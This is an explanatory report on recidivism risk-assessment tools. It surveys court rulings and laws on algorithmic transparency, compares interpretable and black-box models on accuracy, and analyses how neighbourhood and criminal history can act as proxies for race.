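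The court found that the service "fell short of what it is required to do" by ignoring the possibility of bias, as rdnewsnow reported. As a remedy, it declared that the service had broken the statute, but it did not find a breach of Ewert's constitutional rights. To keep using the tools on Indigenous prisoners, the service would at least have to research whether the tools worked differently for that group, and it might have to stop if they did.

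*Ewert* addresses racial disparity more directly than *Loomis* because it requires the agency to look for what Lawson and colleagues call predictive bias. But the agency can do that research without disclosing anything to prisoners, so a secret formula that passed the test would satisfy the ruling. Publishing a formula would not remove the duty to test it on Indigenous prisoners.

### Idaho's open-records law

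The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) originally barred the use of pretrial tools until somebody had shown that they were "free of bias". A tool had to predict successfully at the same rate for people in legally protected groups as for everyone else, and its error rates had to be balanced between the two groups.

The sponsor wrote in *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* (Law360) that the strongest opposition came once it became clear that the tools couldn't be shown to be unbiased. In his view, their users had come close to admitting that the tools were probably biased. He may be right, but the test was also very hard to pass. The invented tool described earlier was calibrated but had unequal false positive rates, so the first draft would have made it illegal in Idaho.

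In *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019), the Idaho Legislature removed the bias test, kept the openness rules, and added a right for the person scored. According to the Legislature's record, nobody in either chamber voted against the final version, which took effect on 1 July 2019.

Idaho's law, now in force as *Pretrial risk assessment tools* in the Idaho Statutes, requires everything the builder used to make or validate a pretrial tool to be open to public inspection, auditing and testing, along with the records of how the tool is used. If a court has considered a score, the parties to the case may review all the data and calculations behind it. Builders and users of a tool may not invoke trade secrecy to keep the public material out of a criminal or civil case. Loomis wanted this disclosure, but he could not have used the Idaho law because it covers only bail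 and release before trial.

The statute sets no penalty for a builder or county that withholds its records. A defendant can ask a judge to order disclosure, and the builder can't object by claiming trade secrecy. A researcher who isn't involved in a case also has a right to inspect the records, but this section of the code provides no procedure for enforcing that right.

The Idaho Supreme Court later added its own rule in *In Re* (2024), an order in force since 1 January 2025. Courts may consider only pretrial tools that the Supreme Court has approved. It approved two, the PSA and the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment (VPRAI), and courts must stop considering either one if it doesn't pass a local validation every five years. Both are points scores, so Idaho's courts see only readable scores at bail hearings. However, the order gives national validation as the reason for approving them and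 doesn't mention readability. It also doesn't require anyone to report results by race.

### Yearly validation of the federal prison tool

Congress required a check for disparities in the First Step Act of 2018, which lets some federal prisoners earn credits toward earlier release by taking part in programmes. A prisoner's risk category, assigned using a tool called PATTERN, helps determine whether those credits can shorten time in prison, so the law requires the Attorney General to review and validate the assessment system every year and publish it on the Justice Department's website. The review must compare reoffending rates among prisoners with the same classification and look for unwarranted differences between demographic groups, a check on predictive bias much like the one called for in *Ewert*.

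The Act's disclosure provisions help researchers and Congress more than individual prisoners. Anyone can read the published scoring sheet, but these provisions don't give a prisoner a procedure for correcting an error on his own form. They also set no penalty for a late or careless review. Congress relies on reports from the Justice Department and audits by its own watchdog, the Government Accountability Office.

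### A human decision in Virginia

The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025) requires the responsible judge or official to make each decision, from pretrial detention through parole and rehabilitation. Its definition of a tool is broad enough to include almost any software that analyses data and produces a prediction, so the requirement applies whether the model is a black box or a simple points score.

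The House of Delegates had passed a version that would have stopped officials from basing a decision solely on a tool's output, according to the Virginia Public Access Project's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool for criminal justice purpose* (2025). The enacted text omits this rule. A judge who follows the score in every case probably complies, because the judge still makes the decision. The law would matter more if Virginia wanted to copy Louisiana, where the parole board has lost much of its power to a score.

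A section of Virginia law lets defendants challenge a tool's recommendation in any way "permitted by law", which preserves their existing rights without adding new ones. The section doesn't require anyone to tell a defendant that a tool was used, show the inputs or publish the formula, and it sets no penalty.

A second bill would require police to report any use of certain AI systems in a criminal investigation, according to PRIA's summary, *Use of artificial intelligence-based tools; covered artificial intelligence, disclosure of use*. The suspect or defence lawyer would see that report and, if police used such a system after an arrest, would be told within 30 days. The state's Attorney General and local residents could sue an agency that didn't comply. The bill is aimed at investigations rather than bail or sentencing scores, and legislators have postponed it until 2027.

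### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) covers more of these decisions than any of the American laws, but most of its rules for risk tools don't apply yet. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned the use of AI systems to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling (automated evaluation of personal data) or on personality traits. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. A prison that scores someone after a conviction can argue that this exception applies. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

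Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems include tools that assess the risk of reoffending without relying solely on profiling, and some systems that assist judges. Their makers must check the data for bias, keep technical documentation, tell users how accurate the system is, and make it transparent enough for users to interpret its output. "Users" here means the police force, prison or court, not the person being scored. Police forces register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see.

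The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) found that several countries had yet to appoint the authorities that will supervise AI systems. Public authorities, such as prison services, that already use a high-risk system by 2 December 2027 have until 2 August 2030 to make it comply, unless somebody significantly changes its design first.

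Article 86 of the Act, as reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 86 AI Act*, also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. If the person asks, whoever used the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. National or EU law can make exceptions.

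The Article 86 right has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it isn't in the sections on high-risk classification and duties that the consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those don't apply until December 2027, so it probably has little practical force before then.

Even in full force, Article 86 would let a court keep using a black-box model. An official could comply by explaining that the software rated a man high risk, that past convictions counted most and that the judge gave the rating some weight. This post-hoc explanation would have all the problems Rudin describes, and the man still couldn't recalculate his score.

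### Whether any rule requires a readable model

These rules would not stop a county from using a complex model, such as a random forest with 500 decision trees, at bail hearings. *Loomis* and *Walls* concern sentencing, but a court that extended their reasoning would require the county to warn the judge and give the defendant a copy of their answers. Under *Ewert*, the county would have to test the model on the groups it scored. Virginia's rule would require a human to make the decision. The First Step Act's conditions would require publication and yearly validation, which are as possible for a random forest as for a checklist.

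Idaho's statute comes closest to requiring an interpretable model, because it requires every pretrial tool to be "transparent" before it lists the disclosure duties. The statute doesn't define the word, so a judge could reasonably decide that a county using a forest of 500 trees had complied once it opened its files and gave the defendant the path his case took through each tree. A defence lawyer could argue that publishing 500 trees doesn't make a model transparent in any useful sense, and the state Supreme Court could still refuse to approve the forest.

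The EU AI Act's rule on interpreting output may not require an interpretable model, since a police force may be able to interpret a score from good instructions and accuracy figures without being able to follow the calculation. The Act could even slightly favour black boxes, because it excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The makers of a simple checklist may therefore be able to argue that none of the high-risk duties apply to them.

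The table sorts the rules by what they require. "Notice" means telling the judge or the person scored that a tool was used or what its limits are. "Inputs" means the facts entered about the person scored.

| Rule | Notice | Inputs | Formula | Validation data | Readable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin Supreme Court, *Loomis* | Written warnings to the judge | Defendant could see the listed answers | No | No, only a warning that a local study is missing | No |
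| Kansas Court of Appeals, *Walls* | No | Every question, answer and item score | No, proprietary material excluded | No | No |
| Supreme Court of Canada, *Ewert* | No | No | No | Agency must research accuracy for Indigenous prisoners | No |
| Idaho Statutes, pretrial tools | No | Yes, for parties to the case | Yes, open to the public | Yes, open to the public | No |
| Idaho Supreme Court, approved tools | No | No | No | Local validation every five years | No |
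| First Step Act | No | No | Yes, system published | Yes, yearly, with a check for group disparities | No |
| Code of Virginia, AI-based tools | No | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, with separate rules for law enforcement | Main elements of the decision, on request | Technical documentation for regulators | Accuracy figures for the user | No |

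## Whether interpretable models predict as well

Rudin's argument for replacing black boxes depends on courts losing little or no accuracy by doing so. Researchers test this using records of people whose outcomes are already known. They fit several kinds of model to some of the records and measure how well each model predicts the outcomes in the rest. In most of these comparisons, the best interpretable model has an AUC within 0.01 or 0.02 of the best black box's. Models short enough to score by hand sometimes trail by more. Few of the studies have checked how the choice of model affects racial disparities.

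### A rule list for Broward County

A rule list is a series of if-then statements. The user reads from the top and stops at the first one that fits. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced a program called CORELS that finds such lists automatically. They tried it on 6,907 people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored with COMPAS before trial in 2013 and 2014. To predict whether someone would face a new charge within two years, it most often produced this list:

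1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Rudin, Wang and Coker used a nearly identical model to show that people can object to a rule once they can read it.

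To build the list, the analyst turns each record into yes-or-no facts, such as "aged 18 to 20", and combines them into about 122 possible conditions. CORELS then looks for the list with the lowest value of

*share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules*

The penalty for each extra rule, λ, was set to 0.005, so a rule had to correct the predictions for at least 0.5% of people, or about 31 of the 6,217 in each training set. There are far too many possible lists to test individually. But adding rules to a list can't reduce the errors and penalties it already has, so if the total for the opening rules is higher than the total for the best complete list found so far, the program can discard every list that begins with them. Once the program has tested or discarded every list, it has proved that no list made from those conditions does better on the training data than the best one it found.

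The lists made correct predictions for 66.5% of the people left out of the training data, and COMPAS did so for 66.0%, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of a new charge. Random forests did no better. None of these results is impressive, since predicting "no new charge" for everyone would have been right about 54% of the time.

When the researchers offered race as an input, CORELS never used it. Its readable four-line lists matched the accuracy of COMPAS, a black-box model, but also had much the same racial gaps in error rates that set off the dispute over COMPAS, with more false positives among Black defendants and more false negatives among white ones. Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had longer records, averaging 4.4 past crimes compared with 2.6 for white defendants.

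### Points scores fitted by computer

Developers have often made points scores by fitting an ordinary regression and rounding the weights. RiskSLIM, the method that Ustun and Rudin (2016) present in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, searches directly for the best whole-number points. It minimises

*average of log(1 + exp(−y × s)) + C × number of items used*

Here *s* is a person's total, including a fixed starting value, and *y* is +1 if the person had the outcome and −1 if not. The first part is the logistic loss, which is large when the total is far from zero and has the opposite sign from *y*. If someone's total is 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person has the outcome and 1.31 if not. The second part adds a penalty, *C*, for each item on the scorecard. In their tests, Ustun and Rudin set *C* at one millionth and kept the scorecards short by capping the number of items. Each item could count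 for −5 to 5 points.

Wang and colleagues used RiskSLIM to build a three-item scorecard from the Broward data. A defendant gets one point for being 31 or younger, one for having at least four prior misdemeanour charges, and one for any charge in the past three years. The formula 1 / (1 + exp(2 − points)) converts the total into a probability of a new charge within two years. That probability is 12% for no points, 27% for one, 50% for two and 73% for three.

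The equivalent scorecard for Kentucky is even simpler, because it uses only the number of prior arrests. It gives one point for at least two arrests, another for at least three and another for at least five.

### Adding up curves

A scorecard like this treats a 31-year-old and a 32-year-old very differently and a 19-year-old and a 31-year-old the same. An Explainable Boosting Machine, or EBM, avoids this by giving each input its own curve. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released the first working version at Microsoft. For a yes-or-no outcome the model has the form

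*log-odds of the outcome = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(prior arrests) + … + a few terms for pairs of inputs*

Each *f* is a curve on a chart. To score a defendant, the user finds the height of each curve at the defendant's value for that input, adds the heights and converts the total into a probability. *Explainable artificial intelligence toward usable and trustworthy computer-aided early diagnosis* (2023), a medical paper that uses the same method, explains that the program builds each curve from many small decision trees. It works on one input at a time and makes only a slight correction at each turn, so that the order of the inputs doesn't matter.

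An EBM is harder to use in court than a scorecard. It can use every input in the data, which for Kentucky would mean dozens of charts. Its curves can also go up and down, so a person's estimated risk may rise at one age and fall at the next for no obvious reason. A lawyer could check how the model treats age, but could hardly repeat the whole calculation during a bail hearing. Wang and colleagues also tried Additive Stumps, a compromise that replaces the curves with steps and uses at most 15 inputs. Their Kentucky model has 28 steps based on 14 inputs.

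### Prisoners released in 1994

The largest early comparison, *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015), used records of 33,796 people who left prison in 15 US states in 1994. Zeng, Ustun and Rudin reduced each record to 48 yes-or-no facts, leaving out race. They compared how well nine methods predicted six outcomes, from any arrest within three years to an arrest for murder or manslaughter. Their interpretable method was SLIM, which they limited to eight items. SLIM, a forerunner of RiskSLIM, gives a yes-or-no prediction instead of a probability.

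SLIM had an AUC of 0.72 for predicting any arrest, compared with 0.73 for the best methods. It was also within 0.02 of the best for drug offences, general violence, domestic violence and sexual violence. It did worse on murder and manslaughter, with an AUC of 0.62 compared with 0.70 for the best black box, but only 0.7% of the group had that outcome. Random forests and ordinary decision trees did no better than guessing on it, although people often recommend decision trees as a readable alternative. A readable format therefore doesn't guarantee a good model, and how the model is fitted matters a great deal.

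These figures overstate SLIM's performance in one respect. Each SLIM model gives only a yes-or-no prediction, so the researchers trained 19 versions for each outcome, some of which predicted arrest more often than others. They calculated the AUC from all 19, but a court would adopt only one.

The records also had no employment history and very little information on education, and fewer than 14% of prisoners had a usable entry for drug treatment. A black-box model might gain more from richer data.

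### Florida and Kentucky

Wang and colleagues ran a more demanding test, with newer data and two tools that courts use. Their data covered 1,954 defendants from Broward County and 250,778 from Kentucky. For each place, they set twelve prediction problems: six kinds of new charge (any, violent, drug, property, felony and misdemeanour), each within six months and within two years. They counted only charges that led to a conviction in Kentucky, but counted every charge in Broward because they lacked that information there.

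They divided each dataset into five parts, trained the models on four and tested them on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. The table gives average AUCs for predictions over two years.

| Model | Broward, any charge | Kentucky, any conviction | Kentucky, violent conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees, black box) | 0.655 | 0.759 | 0.784 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.658 | 0.753 | 0.777 |
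| Logistic regression with many inputs | 0.670 | 0.745 | 0.768 |
| EBM | 0.664 | 0.751 | 0.777 |
| Additive Stumps | 0.651 | 0.748 | 0.770 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.624 | 0.708 | 0.744 |
| PSA | 0.605 | 0.711 | 0.743 |
| COMPAS | 0.631 | – | – |

The Kentucky results are more reliable because the sample is much larger. Across all twelve Kentucky problems, the best interpretable model scored 0.004 to 0.015 below XGBoost, and RiskSLIM scored 0.027 to 0.069 below it.

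Wang and colleagues conclude that courts would lose no practical accuracy by using interpretable models. That is fair for the EBM and Additive Stumps, but less convincing for the scorecards that a defendant could add up by hand, which best fit Rudin's case for readability. Their classification of models is also debatable. They class logistic regression as uninterpretable because it can use too many inputs, but class the EBM as interpretable even though it can use all of them.

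The Kentucky scorecard counts only past arrests, but it predicted who would be convicted again almost as well as the PSA's new-arrest score, which uses seven items. That count alone seems to give Kentucky judges most of the information the PSA score provides about reconviction.

### Moving a model to another state

The new models' lead over COMPAS and the PSA has less to do with their design than it seems, because the new models were trained on local records to predict the exact outcomes used in the test. The PSA's developers used cases from about 300 jurisdictions, and Northpointe seems to have developed the COMPAS scores for people on parole.

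Wang and colleagues removed this advantage by training models in one state and testing them in the other. In predicting any new charge within two years, an EBM trained in Broward had an AUC of 0.663 there, while one trained in Kentucky had 0.612, barely better than the PSA's 0.605. In Kentucky, the locally trained EBM had an AUC of 0.750, while the one trained in Broward had 0.704, slightly below the PSA. Black-box models transferred no better, with XGBoost's AUC dropping from 0.757 to 0.689.

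Some of the loss probably comes from the different ways the two datasets count charges, but the people also differed. In Broward the chance of a new charge was highest between about 18 and 29, while in Kentucky it peaked in the early to mid-thirties. A scorecard that adds a point for youth would suit one place better than the other. A county that wants the higher accuracy has to fit a model to its own records and update it, but many counties have too few cases or no analyst. Wang and colleagues suggest that states could build and update the models instead.

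### Checks by race in Kentucky

The Broward sample was too small to divide by race, so Wang and colleagues checked for racial differences only in Kentucky, where 17% of the people were Black and 81% white. For any conviction within two years, the AUCs were similar in both groups. RiskSLIM had 0.705 for Black defendants and 0.708 for white defendants, the EBM 0.742 and 0.751, and the PSA 0.692 and 0.713. RiskSLIM and the EBM were approximately calibrated for both groups. The PSA's raw point totals were also approximately calibrated, except at the top of the scale, where there were few people.

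RiskSLIM remained roughly calibrated for convictions for violent crime, the kind that worries judges most. The EBM was the most accurate interpretable model, but it did not remain calibrated for these convictions. Its observed conviction rates were irregular in both groups and sometimes fell as the score rose.

The study assessed scores without choosing a cut-off, so it didn't compare false positive and false negative rates. A calibrated model can have very unequal error rates, as the invented tool at the start showed. The Kentucky results suggest that a score means about the same thing for Black and white defendants, at least for convictions in general, but they don't show whether an interpretable model would wrongly rate fewer Black defendants as high risk.

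### Two facts, and the guesses of strangers

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that a formula with two inputs, age and number of past convictions, predicted about as well as COMPAS in Broward County. They also recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants. The participants' predictions were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

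Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy. Participants saw only five facts about each defendant, all of them useful, and learned after every guess whether they had been right. Judges sort through much more information and may never learn whether a defendant reoffended. Nearly half the defendants in the experiment had reoffended, while many outcomes predicted in practice are much rarer.

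Lin and colleagues collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people. Under conditions like those of the original study, they got almost the same result, with participants right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. For violent rearrest, which occurred for only 11% of defendants, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, while participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. Participants overestimated the risk even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the true rate.

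The 89% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because predicting that nobody would be rearrested for violence would have been about as accurate. It is more informative to compare how well each method ranks people by risk. In one group of people from a south-western state, 9% returned to prison. When participants saw fuller descriptions, with ten more facts about matters such as work and drug use, the half they ranked as riskiest included 58% of those who returned, little better than the 50% expected by chance. The riskiest half included 74% when ranked by the LSI-R questionnaire and 80% when ranked by a logistic regression that the researchers fitted.

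The extra facts improved the regression's rankings but did little for people's. This limits what we can conclude from the two-input formula. Age and criminal record may be enough in Broward's data, which contain little else, but more facts can help when available. The researchers still needed only an ordinary regression, not a black box, to get this improvement.

### Newer data and language models

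Rudin co-authored the CORELS, RiskSLIM, 1994 and Kentucky studies, so evidence from outside her group is especially useful. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a 2022 systematic review, found that logistic regression and random forests predicted recidivism about equally well.

A more recent test comes from Catalonia, where prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009. The tool combines 43 facts about a prisoner in a logistic regression. An outside audit had recommended replacing it with CatBoost, a black-box model made of boosted trees. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, compared CatBoost with a SLIM points score, using 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. Both models predicted whether a person would return to prison within five years to serve a new sentence. They were tested on the 1,881 people released in 2019.

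The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct predictions among people who returned to prison with the share among those who didn't. CatBoost scored 70.7%, SLIM 70.0% and RisCanvi 55.3%. RisCanvi had the highest ordinary accuracy of the three, but only because it rated almost everyone as low risk, including 84% of the people who later returned. The new models had roughly ten times as much training data as RisCanvi, so their lead over it is weak evidence about the merits of different formulas. The comparison between SLIM and CatBoost is fairer, and it supports the earlier finding that a black box adds very little accuracy.

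Tests of language models on this task are still limited. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026) asked several commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to predict recidivism in 100 cases. The best result was 71% accuracy, no better than predicting that everyone would reoffend, since 71 of the 100 people did. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) found that adding a language model's predictions to the standard facts about a group of defendants did not help predict recidivism, though the standard facts hardly predicted it in that group either.

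Language models may be more useful for processing text that a points score can't use. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) used one to analyse messages between residents of low-security correctional facilities. The results helped predict recidivism where few other useful facts were available. If gains like this prove large, the claim that interpretable models lose no accuracy will need to be reconsidered. An agency could include the language model's rating in a simple points score, but a defendant still couldn't check how his messages had produced the rating.

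The best interpretable models still predict about as well as the best black-box models on the age and criminal-record data that most court tools use.

### What a short rule can hide

Two models with the same overall accuracy can select different people. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue that simplicity can hurt a disadvantaged group. They consider decisions with a limited number of places, such as release from a crowded jail, and prove that for every simplified rule in their model, some more complex rule chooses people with better outcomes and also chooses more people from the disadvantaged group.

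The proof assumes that a full set of facts gives each person's true chance of the outcome, and that group membership adds nothing once those facts are known. It also assumes that the disadvantaged group has a larger share of the people whose facts look worse.

In an invented example, a court can release 120 of 200 defendants, all of whom have been arrested before. In Group A, 40 people were last arrested long ago and 60 recently. In Group B, 60 were last arrested long ago and 40 recently. In both groups, the chance of a new arrest is 20% if the last arrest was long ago and 50% if it was recent. The court's short rule is based only on whether someone has a prior arrest, so all the defendants tie and the court chooses whom to release at random.

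| Rule | Released from Group A | Released from Group B | Expected new arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from everyone | 60 | 60 | 42 |
| Release Group A's old arrests, then draw from everyone else | 70 | 50 | 39 |
| Release all old arrests, then draw from everyone else | 52 | 68 | 30 |

Giving priority to people in Group A with old arrests leads to fewer new arrests than the random draw and releases more of Group A, which is the double improvement in the theorem. But this rule uses group membership, and American court tools leave race out. Giving priority to everyone with an old arrest, regardless of group, prevents many more arrests but releases fewer people from Group A. With only these facts, no group-blind rule can beat the random draw on both counts. This weakens the theorem as an argument for complex, race-blind models.

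Kleinberg and Mullainathan nevertheless identify a real danger in short rules. When a rule doesn't distinguish old arrests from recent ones, Group A's average risk is 38% and Group B's is 32%. An official who had only that rule could predict better by counting membership of Group A against people, even though membership adds no information once the date of the last arrest is known. They describe this as simplicity turning disadvantage into bias.

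The example also assumes that arrests accurately record crime, and label bias would change the result. If police caught everyone who reoffended in Group A but only four out of five in Group B, an arrest rate of 20% in both groups would mean that 20% of Group A and 25% of Group B had reoffended. A rule that ranked the groups equally would favour Group B, and using more facts to predict arrests better wouldn't correct this.

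### Choosing among equally accurate models

When Zeng and colleagues predicted any arrest, eight of their nine methods had AUCs of 0.72 or 0.73. Statisticians use the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many different models are about equally accurate. If that is true of short rules, a developer can choose among them, and some may have smaller gaps between groups than others.

Wang and colleagues did not look for interpretable models with smaller gaps between groups, because most methods for reducing those gaps made the model uninterpretable. They thought that combining the two aims would take new algorithms. Singh and Castillo have now tried one in Catalonia. They first found an accurate points score. Then, among scores whose error on the training data was no more than one percentage point higher, they searched for the one with the smallest gap in false positive or false negative rates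 between groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

Among people released in 2019, the largest remaining gap was about five percentage points. The search explains only part of this result, because the ordinary points score already had fairly small gaps for those people: 2.5 percentage points in false positive rates and 5.9 in false negative rates. On the training data, the ordinary score's false positive gap had been much larger, at 30 percentage points. Gaps can evidently change a good deal in size from one set of releases to another, so an agency would need to keep checking them.

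When there are many good models, a person's rating may depend on which one the agency happened to choose. Singh and Castillo collected 78 points scores with similar accuracy and similar gaps. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of the people released in 2019. For the other 30% or so, at least one score predicted a return to prison and at least one did not.

They propose giving each prisoner the lowest rating that any of the 78 scores produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. This cut the false positive rate from 43% with the ordinary points score to 28%, while balanced accuracy stayed at about 71%. But the false negative rate rose from 17% to 31%, so more people who would return to prison got a low rating. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how a society weighs needless imprisonment against further crime.

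An American developer could run the same search for racial gaps. The developer would need to know each person's race while fitting the model, though the finished score wouldn't use race. The Catalan study shows that the method can work with a readable score, but not how much it would reduce the gap between Black and white defendants in an American court.

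## How permitted inputs can stand in for race

Risk assessment tools in American courts leave race out of their formulas, but most of the facts they use differ on average between Black and white defendants. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) note that algorithms often produce different predictions by race even when race is not an input. The difference can come from where people live, how police make arrests, or how a model sets its weights, and fixing one of these may not fix the others.

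### Equal offending, unequal scores

In each of two invented neighbourhoods, Northside and Southside, 40% of released defendants commit another offence. Police patrol Northside more heavily, so an offence there leads to an arrest 75% of the time, compared with 50% in Southside. Of 100 Black defendants, 80 live in Northside, and of 100 white defendants, 80 live in Southside. A developer trains a model to predict rearrest, with neighbourhood as its only input.

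| | Northside | Southside | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit another offence | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that an offence leads to arrest | 75% | 50% | 70% | 55% |
| Rearrested | 30% | 20% | 28% | 22% |
| Average score | 30% | 20% | 28% | 22% |

The Black defendants' average score is six percentage points higher, although the two groups offend equally and the developer never used race. The model is also calibrated. Among both Black and white residents of Northside, 30% of those with a score of 30% are rearrested, so the standard regression check would find no predictive bias. An auditor who had only arrest records could not tell that anything was wrong.

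Two conditions together produce the gap. The groups live in different places, so neighbourhood is a proxy for race. Police also catch a larger share of offenders in Northside, so the label overstates offending there relative to Southside, which is label bias. If both groups lived in the two neighbourhoods in equal numbers, each would average 25%, and if police caught the same share of offenders everywhere, neighbourhood would not predict rearrest.

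Policing can vary by neighbourhood. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, cite a Seattle study that used surveys and street observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. It found that concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. Another study used mobile phone movements to measure speeding and found that police issued tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods, even after accounting for how fast people drove.

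### Weights that grow when race is left out

Leaving race out of a model can also change the weights on the inputs that remain. Suppose police in both neighbourhoods are quicker to arrest Black people than white people for the same offence. In Northside, 35% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants are now rearrested. In Southside, the figures are 25% and 20%.

Among people of the same race, living in Northside raises the chance of rearrest by 10 percentage points. But a model that doesn't use race can only compare everyone in Northside, where most people are Black, with everyone in Southside, where most people are white. The rearrest rate is 34% in Northside and 21% in Southside, so the model gives Northside a weight of 13 points.

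Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, describe this effect with a standard formula for what happens when a regression omits a relevant variable:

*weight without race = weight with race + (effect of race × link between race and the input)*

In the example, 13 = 10 + (5 × 0.6). The 5 is the difference in rearrest rates between Black and white people in the same neighbourhood. The 0.6 is the Black share of defendants in Northside (80%) minus the share in Southside (20%). The extra three points come from race, although the model has no data on it. These points widen the gap in average scores from 6 points to 7.8.

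If race makes no difference once the other inputs are known, the weight does not grow. This was true in the original example, which still had a six-point gap. A developer could therefore correct every inflated weight and still leave most of a racial gap in place.

People use the word "proxy" for both effects, and often for any input they think unfair. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, says the definition is far from obvious. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019) says an unbiased tool must leave out race, perform similarly across racial groups, and use no factor so strongly correlated with race that it could count as a proxy. Whoever applies this definition must still decide how strong a correlation makes a factor a proxy.

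### Neighbourhood and COMPAS

In *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, a paper for the 2020 meeting of the American Economic Association, Jabri (2019) estimated how much neighbourhood contributes to COMPAS scores. The data covered 4,775 men in Broward County, which is highly segregated. On average, Black defendants lived in census tracts (small areas defined for the census) where 61% of residents were Black, compared with 23% for white defendants.

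Jabri could not see the COMPAS formula, and equivant would not comment on the formula's inputs. So Jabri used regressions to estimate how the scores varied with each man's criminal record, age and charge, and with the poverty, education, employment and racial make-up of his census tract. The tract characteristics accounted for less than 4% of the variation that the regressions could explain, but about a fifth of the gap between the average scores of Black and white men.

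Jabri then subtracted the tract's estimated effect from each score and classified about the same number of men as high risk, counting medium scores as high.

| | Original scores | Neighbourhood effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, everyone | 62.8% | 62.5% |
| False positive rate, Black men | 50.7% | 47.5% |
| False positive rate, white men | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| False negative rate, Black men | 28.1% | 29.9% |
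| False negative rate, white men | 54.2% | 49.0% |

Removing the neighbourhood effect barely reduced accuracy and narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and white men from about 29 percentage points to 20. But most of the narrowing came from a higher rate among white men. The number of high ratings was held roughly constant, so when fewer Black men received them, more white men did.

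The results do not prove that COMPAS uses anyone's address. The questionnaire asks about crime in the defendant's neighbourhood, but it also asks about friends and drug use, and those answers may vary by neighbourhood. Jabri accepts that the tract figures could reflect such answers. If they do, deleting the neighbourhood questions would change the scores less than the table suggests.

Age and criminal record also contribute to the racial gap, but a developer who removed them would lose much of the model's ability to predict rearrest. Black men in the sample averaged 33 years old, compared with 38 for white men, and had twice as many prior offences. When Jabri predicted rearrest directly, leaving out either age or criminal record reduced the model's explanatory power by more than a third, whereas leaving out the tract characteristics made almost no difference.

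### How much of the gap comes from criminal history

Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, studied the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), a points score that federal probation officers use to plan supervision. It has fifteen items worth up to 18 points in total. To separate race from age, sex and type of offence, they paired each Black person with a white person who was similar in all three, for a sample of about 33,000 people.

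In a sample that paired Black people with white people, Black people averaged 7.4 points on the PCRA and white people 6.2. Criminal history accounted for 66% of the difference, and employment and education for 28%. Items on family and social support, drugs and alcohol, and motivation to change added very little. In a larger sample without the pairing, the gap was nearly two points, and criminal history, which on the PCRA includes points for being young, accounted for 73% of it.

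Criminal history has a large effect partly because it supplies half of the available points, but how a tool measures it also matters. Of the PCRA's criminal-history items, the number of prior arrests showed the largest racial difference. Skeem and Lowenkamp cite an analysis of sentencing guidelines in four jurisdictions that found a smaller racial difference in criminal-history scores, and a review of 21 studies that found almost no difference on one research scale. A developer therefore has some control over how much of the gap a tool carries over, for example by counting convictions instead of arrests, as the PSA does.

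Legal scholars disagree about which inputs are objectionable. Bernard Harcourt has called criminal history a proxy for race. Sonja Starr accepts criminal history, because it bears on how much blame a person deserves, but objects to employment, education and marital status. On the PCRA, the inputs Starr objects to contribute less than half as much to the racial gap as criminal history does.

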